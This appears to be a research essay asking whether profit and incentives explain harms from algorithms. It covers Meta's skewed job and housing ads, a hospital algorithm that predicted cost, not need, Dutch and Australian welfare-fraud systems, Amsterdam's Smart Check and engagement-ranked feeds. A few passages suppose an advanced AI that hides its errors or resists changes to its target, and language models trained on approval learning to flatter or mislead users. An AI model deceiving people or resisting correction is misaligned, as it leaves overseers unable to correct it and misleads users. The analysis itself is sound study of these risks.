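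In 2022 Meta settled with the US Department of Justice over allegations of discriminatory advertising and agreed to change how it delivers housing advertisements. It built the Variance Reduction System, which compares two ratios for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all advertisements the eligible audience saw in the past 30 days, and the delivery ratio is its share of the showings of the advertisement being measured. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two ratios across all groups. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but women get 60% of the showings and men 40%, the differences add up to 20 percentage points and the variance is 10.

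The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the shares closer together. Meta has to keep the variance by gender within 10 points for 91.7% of housing advertisements shown at least 1,000 times.

Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of advertisements that were identical except that one in each pair carried the housing label, which turns the system on. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance by race was above 10 points without the label and below 10 points with it. But the labelled advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person reached cost the advertiser 12% more. In four of six tests with an advertisement for a hair product, both groups they compared saw the labelled version less.

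The settlement permits an advertisement to reach fewer women than men because it counts showings, not people. If Meta showed an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the variance by gender would be zero.

Meta also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, for which the settlement sets no targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advertisement as housing, 43–44% of its audience was Black. When they labelled it as employment or credit, the figure was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% with no label. The company and the advertisement were the same, and the main known difference was whether Meta was legally required to meet targets. This is close to the kind of comparison needed to test the common-cause claim, and it suggests that legal penalties made the difference. But the evidence comes from one advertisement, run three times under each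 label.

### European rulings on job advertisements

In Europe the legal cases have been about jobs. The campaign group Global Witness ran job advertisements on Facebook and specified only that the viewers should be adults who lived in the country or had recently been there, according to its *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm*. Berty Bannor of the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann said in an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Agency, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, that the advertisements were for real vacancies and used gender-neutral pictures and wording. Facebook showed the advertisements for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women.

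In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm does not discriminate by gender. The institute said Facebook must revise the algorithm, according to a report carried by the television station KVIA. HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* reports that France's equality regulator, the Défenseur des droits, also ruled against Meta in October 2025. The regulator recommended that Meta make its delivery of job advertisements non-discriminatory. LexisNexis' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* reports that the company rejected the ruling.

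Both bodies found indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. Such a finding doesn't require intent, so we can infer little about Meta's motives from the rulings.

### Whether Meta profits from the skew

Meta earns money by giving each space to the advertisement with the highest score. Showing a job advertisement to fewer women is a by-product that earns Meta nothing in itself. But removing the skew has a cost, and who bears it depends on the method.

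In the invented example, assume that every advertiser pays its full bid for each click. The platform then earns $4.60 from the 2,000 showings. It has at least three ways to balance the audience for the job advertisement:

- It can give the employer all 1,000 women at $0.20 a click. The platform's income falls to $4.00.
- It can show the job advertisement to only 400 men and give the other 600 men to the games company. Its income falls to $4.30, and no additional woman hears about the job.
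- It can raise the employer's bids for women just above the shop's. The employer then wins all 1,000 women at about $0.30 a click. The platform's income rises to about $5.00, and the employer pays about 25% more for each person it reaches.

A platform seeking only income would raise the employer's bids. Meta's system does adjust bids, and Imana and colleagues found that advertisers paid more but had no data on Meta's income. The researchers also tried splitting an advertiser's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. Meta could therefore have served users and advertisers better, though its failure to do so might reflect indifference or poor engineering as much as a wish to protect revenue.

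Profit has a more mixed effect on the predictions. A Facebook spokesperson told Global Witness that the system tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in". When men and women click on an ad at different rates, the platform earns more by showing it more often to the group that clicks more. But if Facebook underestimated women's interest in STEM careers, it lost clicks and revenue, so it had a reason to correct the mistake.

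Market discipline is weak here because women don't know which job advertisements they weren't shown. Ali and colleagues point out that anyone can pick up a newspaper aimed at other people and read the advertisements, but a Facebook user can't easily see the ones Facebook shows to others. The employer pays the platform and could complain, but it has little reason to because it gets its clicks at a price it agreed to.

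Competition doesn't solve the problem either. Lambrecht and Tucker note that showing ads to women costs more than showing them to men, so an employer that insists on reaching both equally puts itself at a disadvantage. This differs from the hiring discrimination described by the economist Gary Becker, who argued that prejudiced employers lose out because rivals can hire the workers they reject at lower wages. Employers also can't fix the cause themselves, as a hospital can by replacing an algorithm that measures the wrong thing, because the price of reaching women depends on what other advertisers, such as clothes shops, are willing to pay.

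If all advertisers valued men and women equally, the skew from price would disappear, but the skew from predictions would remain, because even a charity's software would probably learn from past clicks to show ads for lumber jobs to men. The case therefore supports the weak form of the common-cause claim and counts against the strong form.

### Whether the mechanism could lead to catastrophe

It is hard to see how skewed job advertisements could plausibly lead to catastrophe. More capable AI could predict people's interests more accurately and might divide audiences further. That would worsen the discrimination, but the system would still control only who sees which advertisement. People have also been able to detect the problem and partly correct it. Ali and colleagues demonstrated the skew for a little over $8,500, and three years later a settlement required Meta to reduce it in housing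 advertisements.

The same auctions might contribute to a catastrophe indirectly, through politics. Advertisers could use them to deliver AI-written political messages far more persuasive than today's, and the richest bidders might gain enough influence to stop voters from reversing the bidders' decisions. But the danger would then come mostly from the persuasion and the concentration of wealth, and the studies of job advertisements provide no evidence for either. The ranking of ordinary posts for engagement is a more direct reason to worry about political influence.

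## A hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Researchers found that software American hospitals had bought was passing over sick Black patients because it predicted how much each patient would cost. Unlike employers who advertise on Facebook, the hospitals could do something about the cause. When the researchers and the software's maker changed it to predict illness as well as cost, most of the bias disappeared.

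### How hospitals chose patients for extra care

Many US hospitals run care management programmes for people with complicated illnesses. These programmes provide attention from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with a primary care doctor. They are expensive, so hospitals can offer them to only a small share of patients, and they buy software to help choose who gets in.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used products without naming it. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies it as Impact Pro, which Optum sells. Optum belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the country's largest health insurer.

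The software used a year of a patient's insurance records to predict their total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores for its programme. It also referred everyone above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who considered whether the programme would help.

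### Equal costs and unequal illness

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The researchers compared each patient's score with their actual bills and illnesses in the year the score was meant to predict.

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure than White patients with the same score.

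This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting transport or time off work, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. They cite an experiment that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

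Suppose a programme has one place left and two candidates. Carol, who is White, has diabetes and high blood pressure. She sees her specialists regularly and will cost $12,000 next year, including $2,000 for emergency visits and hospital stays. Denise, who is Black, has diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and heart failure. She can't get time off for appointments, so she will cost only $11,500, but $9,000 of that will be for emergency visits and hospital stays. Software that gives the place to the patient with the higher predicted cost would choose Carol, even if it predicted both totals to the dollar and had no data on race.

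### What changed when the target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what each model predicted, to measure the effect of that choice. The table covers the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all avoidable costs | Group's share of all active chronic illnesses |
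|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

News reports and later summaries more often cite a larger effect, an increase in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the software was supposed to forecast. That information would not be available for a real forecast, so the table is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve.

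Optum repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. When the algorithm instead predicted an index that combined cost with health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

### Whether money chose the target

One explanation is that the people paying for care wanted forecasts of cost, so developers supplied them. The Star Tribune reports that hospitals had begun using such programs to cope with contracts that made them bear some of the financial risk of expensive patients. UnitedHealth's response to the study also fits this explanation. The company said the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do." Forecasts of cost have other commercial uses. An insurer quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to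 Address Bias* said it used algorithms in almost all of its business, from care management to actuarial work and marketing.

The other explanation is that developers wanted to find the sickest patients and chose a bad measure. Insurance records give costs in dollars but have no column for "future health needs", and *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) points out that need is hard to define, let alone measure. Obermeyer and colleagues found that academic groups and government agencies had built similar algorithms. This is some evidence against profit as the cause, though many of these organisations also have to pay for care or control its cost.

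Criminal courts are a better comparison because they don't pay for patients' care. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) describes algorithms that help judges decide whom to release before trial. Their designers want to predict crime, but they can't observe all of it, so they predict re-arrest. If police arrest one group more readily than another, the forecast reflects that difference. A shortage of good data can evidently produce this kind of bias even when there is no commercial reason to prefer the proxy.

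Each explanation can be true of different buyers. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that some developers predict cost as a stand-in for need, while others want to find expensive patients so they can spend less on them. Judging by the results in the table, though, even a hospital that cared only about saving money would probably not have chosen to predict total cost.

Care management reduces spending mainly by preventing emergencies, and it increases spending on primary care. A hospital looking for savings should therefore want to enroll patients like Denise, whose expensive emergencies it might prevent. Predicting avoidable cost instead of total cost raised the share of Black patients in the selected group by 6.9 percentage points. Predicting illness raised it by another 5.7 points, but the selected group then accounted for less of the avoidable cost.

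A hospital could therefore have made a little over half of the improvement without giving up any of its apparent savings, so that part of the bias looks like a mistake. Only the rest required a choice between saving money and reaching the sickest people. This division is rough because it comes from one hospital, and the models show where avoidable costs occur, not how much of them a programme would prevent. Still, it suggests that better incentives alone would have left much of the bias in place until somebody noticed the error.

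Optum's willingness to help also fits the view that this was a mistake. It confirmed the result and began working on a new target before New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019. The regulators demanded that UnitedHealth show the software was not discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that they called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not". Optum may have expected bad publicity, so its cooperation doesn't prove that it had good intentions from the start.

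The algorithms' continued use is harder to explain as a simple mistake. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, and that many developers still presented cost forecasts as forecasts of "health risks" or "health needs". He gave no count, but if he is right, a published error with a known remedy persisted for more than four years. Hospitals may have had too little reason to replace software that forecast their costs well, especially when the patients who lost out never saw their scores. That would be an incentive problem even if the original choice to predict cost was an honest mistake.

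### When an insurer uses AI to refuse care

An insurer has a clearer financial reason to leave an error uncorrected when the error leads it to refuse treatment. This applies particularly to Medicare Advantage, in which the US government pays private insurers to cover mostly older people. The insurers generally receive a fixed sum for each member, so they keep more money when they approve less care.

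At the same Senate hearing in February 2024, Elizabeth Warren cited investigations that accused these insurers of using algorithms to systematically deny necessary care, according to her office's *At Hearing, Warren Calls Out Medicare Advantage Insurers* (2024). Obermeyer told the senators that software trained on past decisions would repeat unjust refusals on a large scale. Even if this happened by accident, it would save the insurer money, and the patient would have to discover the mistake and fight it, possibly while seriously ill.

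Patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that the company used a prediction tool called nH Predict to cut short Medicare Advantage members' care after they left hospital, against their doctors' advice. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed claims for breach of contract to go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

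Regulators have mostly responded by requiring a person to take part in decisions. Medicare's rules for 2024 require a medical professional to review coverage decisions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches*. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, told senators that insurers still needed clearer guidance on the proper use of algorithms. A California law that took effect in January 2025 reserves decisions about medical necessity for doctors and other licensed professionals.

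The hospital study gives a reason to doubt that this will be enough, because the doctors corrected little of the algorithm's bias. Optum had called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", partly because doctors also used their own expertise, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. If the doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score, the figure would have been 26.9%. The doctors had no obvious financial reason to follow the score, whereas a reviewer employed by an insurer might have one.

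Other rules deal with discrimination directly. A 2024 federal rule required hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to start making reasonable efforts by May 2025 to find and reduce discrimination by tools that support care decisions. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* reports that the state told insurers in July 2024 to test AI for bias. The state's memo covers underwriting and pricing, so it wouldn't help someone whose insurer has refused to cover an operation.

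Medicare has also created a financial reason to refuse care. In June 2025 it announced a six-state trial, due to start in January 2026, in which private companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments. The companies receive a share of the money saved when patients don't get those treatments, although a clinician must make any final decision to refuse. If patients win appeals against these companies more often than against reviewers paid a fixed fee, that would be good evidence that sharing the savings affects the decisions.

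### How far this resembles misaligned AI

Brauner and Chan are right that this case resembles advanced AI, since in both people want one thing and a system optimises another. Developers make a similar substitution when they train chat assistants on users' approval.

The usual tests can also miss the fault. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that bias from a badly measured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. Anyone who checked Impact Pro's forecasts against patients' bills would have concluded that it was accurate and treated both races alike.

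A more powerful system can make the problem worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) returned to the same case, trained simple and complex models to predict cost, and tested how well they identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. Leaving out some of the available information could make the selection more accurate and fairer. A likely reason is that some information, such as how often someone sees a specialist, improves spending forecasts partly by revealing who has easy access to care. This is a small version of a central worry about advanced AI, that a system may serve people worse as it gets better at pursuing the wrong target.

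But the hospital algorithm predicted total cost, as its developers had told it to, and anyone with access to the design could see that target and replace it. Yudkowsky and Soares fear hidden aims that nobody chose, which could arise even if developers specified the right target. The hospital case is good evidence that people find it hard to specify what they want in a form a computer can use, but not about whether AI systems will develop aims of their own.

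The two faults would also need very different corrections. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the scores with medical records, and the software could not hide its errors or resist a change to its target. A far more capable AI that understood its developers' plans might do both. Supervisors might also lack an independent record of the right answer if the AI was working on problems that no human could solve.

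A more capable AI system would not by itself turn a cost forecast into a catastrophe. A perfect forecast would still favour Carol over Denise, but it would only give doctors a number. The danger would be greater if hospitals let an AI system control their budgets and told it to minimise spending, because it could save money by leaving patients undiagnosed. Even then, the resulting deaths would show up in hospital records, and managers could switch the system off unless they could no longer run the hospital without it.

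## Government systems for detecting welfare fraud

Automated systems helped the Dutch and Australian governments demand large sums from people who often owed nothing. Welfare agencies have no shareholders or competitors, so if profit and competition caused most AI harms, these agencies should do less damage than a platform or an insurer. Nobody made a profit, but ministers and officials in both countries stood to gain from showing savings and looking tough on fraud. Amsterdam later tried to build a fair system for similar work, but it was also biased.

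### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, and up to 96% for parents on low incomes. The tax administration pays this allowance in advance and calculates the correct amount later, so families who received too much must repay the excess.

The rules on repayment left little room for honest mistakes. In 2004 the government's legal advisers recommended a clause allowing exceptions in extreme cases. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' report of a parliamentary inquiry, says the cabinet refused essentially because it wanted the benefits office to run like a machine. Under the "all or nothing" approach then adopted, a parent who had not paid part of their own contribution could lose the allowance for the whole year. Poorer families had to repay more because they had received more.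 Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that if officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, they assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent then couldn't get an affordable repayment plan.

In 2013 the Dutch tax administration introduced a risk classification model to choose which applications to check. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and scored new ones on several dozen indicators. One indicator was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores. Officials stopped payments to high-scoring applicants and examined their files by hand, but they couldn't see what had produced the scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory.

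The model was responsible for only part of the scandal. Amnesty calls it a "small but important" aspect. The tax administration also had a team that looked for childcare agencies that organised fraud, and officials could stop the allowances of every parent who used a suspect agency. The team assumed that 80% of these parents were "bad" and 20% "good". A senior official, Hans Blokpoel, later testified that no particular evidence supported those figures. In one case, officials decided to stop the allowances of about 302 parents more than a month before anyone visited the agency to check its records. After the visit, the authorities concluded there was no evidence of fraud there.

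Nobody knows exactly how many families suffered. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years. Some families lost their homes, and the authorities took hundreds of children from their parents, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024). The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021.

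### The rewards for finding fraud

In spring 2013 Dutch media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to claim housing and healthcare benefits. The case put pressure on the whole benefits office, even though it had nothing to do with childcare. The cabinet set up an anti-fraud committee under Prime Minister Mark Rutte. In February 2014 managers at the tax administration lowered the standard for stopping a family's benefits from "serious doubt" to "reasonable doubt". Gerard Blankestijn, who ran the benefits office, testified that they did so partly because employees were under great pressure to tackle fraud.

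*Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a second and broader inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, concluded that members of parliament and journalists had helped drive the tough policy. This finding is more credible because politicians seldom blame their own institution.

The benefits office also had a financial target. Under a "business case" drawn up in 2013, it received €25 million a year for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by reducing incorrect payments. The 2024 inquiry concluded that this gave officials a reason to look for more fraud "even where none existed". The target rewarded them for saving or recovering money, and the office lost nothing when a family was evicted or a couple divorced. Blankestijn said the office recouped the money through routine work, such as turning down applicants who didn't live in the Netherlands, rather than by hunting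 for fraudsters.

The best evidence that the target changed what officials did comes from late 2018, when the office tried to meet it by reassigning staff who should have been handling parents' objections to monitoring. In December, on her second day in the job, the office's director had to delay 1,950 objections by six weeks. This is much like a company moving people from its complaints desk to its sales team to meet a quarterly target.

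However, the target can't explain why the penalties were so harsh, because officials were already demanding full repayment for small errors years before the business case existed. Blokpoel also told the 2020 inquiry that his colleagues on the tax side first asked whether a mistake was deliberate, and usually just corrected it. The tax administration also planned to raise extra revenue through stricter tax monitoring, so financial pressure alone doesn't explain why the benefits side was harsher. The benefits law, and the way officials read it, probably mattered more.

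The judges' conduct is even harder to explain by financial incentives. They had no savings target, but the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, and the inquiry found that the courts had applied the law more ruthlessly than its text required. The tax administration also ran its benefits office on the business case until 2019, so it is unclear from the timing whether ending that practice or the court's change of position helped parents more.

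A savings target also doesn't explain why the model used nationality. It gives officials a reason to look for people who owe money, but not to assume that those people are foreign. Amnesty attributes the choice to a belief among the system's designers or users that people of some nationalities were more likely to commit fraud. Acting on that belief may have carried less political risk because people without Dutch citizenship can't vote in parliamentary elections.

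### How Robodebt invented debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme needed no machine learning. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging", according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The department spread the year's income evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual earnings.

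In a hypothetical example with simplified rules, the benefit is $500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of the benefit, and every dollar earned above that reduces it by 50 cents.

Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses her job. She claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. She receives $6,500, the amount she is entitled to.

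1. The tax office has a record of $26,000 in earnings for the year.
2. The department divides this by 26 and concludes that Mia earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no job.
3. At $1,000 a fortnight she would lose $450 of her benefit and be entitled to only $50.
4. The department concludes that it overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights, and demands $5,850.

Suppose Tom also claims for 13 fortnights, but he earns a steady $1,000 a fortnight all year and hides it. The calculation gives him the same debt of $5,850, and he really owes it. Annual income alone can't distinguish Tom from Mia, but a few payslips could.

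Averaging works for people with steady pay, but many people on benefits don't have it. Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the official inquiry into the scheme, wrote in The Conversation that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

### Why the scheme lasted four years

The scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). A Royal Commission into the scheme heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

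Many people pointed out the error while the scheme was running, and public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases. The government nevertheless kept raising debts by averaging alone until November 2019. Ignorance is a poor explanation for an error that lasted four years, because the Australian department could have found it with simple arithmetic, whereas the bias in the American hospital software was hard to see.

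The Royal Commission's explanation was closer to the incentive argument. The preface to its report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes a rushed scheme and public servants who went to great lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". The commission also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Ministers wanted savings they could announce, officials wanted to satisfy ministers, and neither group had to pay Mia's $5,850.

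The government did not save money overall. In 2020 it reached a $1.2 billion settlement with the victims, which is more than it had wrongly recovered. The report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to the "unreality of its projected savings". But the people who promised the savings got credit for them years before the settlement. A firm can make the same mistake when it pays bonuses on this year's sales and leaves next year's managers to deal with the refunds.

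Electoral incentives also helped to expose the scheme. The opposition Labor party promised a Royal Commission before the 2022 election and set one up after winning. Voters can therefore give politicians a reason to investigate harms as well as to cause them, although this investigation began almost three years after the government stopped averaging.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

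Amsterdam knew about the childcare scandal when it began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. Caseworkers were already deciding which applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank records and sometimes visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) says the aim was to keep people from going into debt by having to repay excess benefits, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

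The model used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postal codes because these can reveal ethnicity. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The city consulted outside experts and a council that included welfare recipients. The council helped shorten the list of inputs but then called on the city to abandon the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate.

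Tests in 2022 showed that leaving out nationality had not prevented bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
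| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on every measure except the third, where a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. These measures generally can't all be equal across groups when the groups differ in the share of applications worth investigating. The figures imply that, in the city's data, staff had labeled about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones as worth investigating. But this label was itself a proxy, and the city admitted that its staff had applied it subjectively.

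The city chose to equalise how often people in each group were wrongly flagged, so that each group would bear the same burden of wrongful investigations. The model had been nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and they did the reverse for the other cases. This nearly closed the gap. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

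The city then tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors. Its biases on nationality and gender had also reversed, so it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse also found a bias against parents, which the city had not tested for.

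Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the bar for flagging too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Chance may account for some of it in a pilot of this size. The underlying numbers are also somewhat uncertain, because privacy law meant the city had to run Lighthouse's tests itself, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

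### Why Amsterdam stopped

The team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him for it.

In 2013 Dutch politicians were afraid of looking soft on fraud. Ten years later, after a cabinet had fallen, the Amsterdam politician in charge was more worried about looking careless about discrimination, and he stopped a harmful system within months. This fits the common-cause claim well, since the decision changed along with the political rewards. But Amsterdam's officials also seem to have cared about fairness for its own sake, and they had little to lose by dropping the model because it didn't work.

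Bias in Amsterdam's welfare checks continued after the decision. The city went back to caseworkers, who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. Political pressure led the city to drop a new algorithm that journalists were examining, but has so far done much less to reduce caseworkers' long-standing bias, which attracts little attention.

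### Whether budget pressure explains the bias

In the Dutch national system and in Robodebt, savings targets worked much as profit does in a company, rewarding officials for money recovered or not paid out, while the harm to claimants did not appear in the organisation's accounts. The victims were in a weaker position than most customers because they could not switch to another agency. These two cases support a broader version of the incentive argument that includes budgets and votes, though neither profit nor competition explains them.

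Amsterdam's welfare fraud model counts against the broader version of the incentive explanation. The city said it wanted fairness, spent roughly €500,000 on the project and tested repeatedly for bias, but the model was still biased, as the technical explanation predicts.

One reply is that budget pressure did influence Amsterdam, because it led the city to look for incorrect claims in the first place. The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the public register entry for Smart Check, lists keeping welfare affordable among the system's aims. Internal documents projected savings of €2.4 million a year. A city spokesperson said that the national welfare system "obliges municipalities to punish". Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A savings target gives a city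 no reason to build one.

The reply is partly right. Budget pressure helps explain why Amsterdam built a tool that could send investigators to people's homes rather than one that could send those people money. De Zwart's algorithm would probably have been biased too if the city had trained it on old records, but its errors would have been less harmful, because being overlooked for an offer of help is less bad than being wrongly investigated.

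Budget pressure can't explain whom the model wrongly flagged. The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants in the first test. That bias nearly vanished after reweighting and reversed in the pilot, while the city's finances and its reasons for checking claims stayed much the same. Removing the motive to save money would probably have made errors less harmful without making the model accurate or fair. Even a generous welfare office has to check some claims, if only to avoid overpaying people and later having to ask for the money back.

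The answer is different for Robodebt. The department probably would not have defended such a simple error for so long if ministers had gained nothing from announcing savings. The Dutch scandal falls in between, because the savings target made officials more aggressive but the harsh law already existed.

### Whether the same pressures could lead to catastrophe

Automation made Robodebt worse by making it cheap to accuse people. If the department had needed to pay someone to read Mia's payslips before accusing her, it would have sent fewer and more accurate demands. Much more capable AI could also make every later step cheaper, such as answering her complaint and arguing against her appeal. A government that valued savings over accuracy could then pursue many more people than its staff could handle today.

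The same AI could also collect the payslips and find that Mia owed nothing. Robodebt used a crude method, and better technology could have corrected it at little cost. Whether a more capable system helps or hurts people like Mia depends heavily on what ministers and officials gain from accuracy, so in this case the incentive argument does apply to more powerful systems.

Wrongful debts ruin lives, but they fall far short of threatening human survival, and people in both countries eventually stopped them. In the Netherlands, the national ombudsman, journalists and finally the courts forced a change, and in Australia a court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. For the mechanism to produce a permanent loss of control, AI would have to weaken these institutions as well as the benefits office. That could happen if governments also automated appeals and oversight to save money. Dutch judges failed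 to protect parents for years even though AI wasn't making their decisions, which suggests that such safeguards are weaker than they look, but those judges could still change their minds.

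## Language models trained on approval, sales and clicks

A company can train a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chat assistant, on whether people liked its answers, bought the product or clicked on the post, so that a commercial measure shapes what it writes. Social media companies have used a simpler version of this method for years. This case links present harm to misalignment more closely than the earlier ones, because a model can learn to flatter or mislead people even though its developers asked it to be truthful.

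### Feeds that rank posts by engagement

A social media platform has far more posts than anyone will read, so it has to choose which to show first. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, did this by predicting ten ways a user might react to a post, such as sharing it, replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, call such reactions *revealed preferences*, as opposed to the *stated preferences* people express when asked. For example, a man on a diet who finishes the biscuits reveals a preference for eating them, though he would probably say he preferred not to.

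In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten posts in each user's ranked feed and the ten newest posts from accounts that user followed. The users then answered questions about all the posts in random order.

The ranked posts expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much posts ordinarily vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24. Users wanted the ranked posts slightly more overall, by 0.06, but they wanted the ranked political posts less than the newest political posts, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site.

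The comparison with followed accounts makes this good evidence about the ranking itself, because people who enjoy angry politics can already follow angry politicians. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that Twitter favoured emotionally charged and toxic posts. The lasting effect on people is less clear. Users in the 2023 audit felt worse about their opponents immediately after reading the ranked posts, but an experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility over two weeks to three months.

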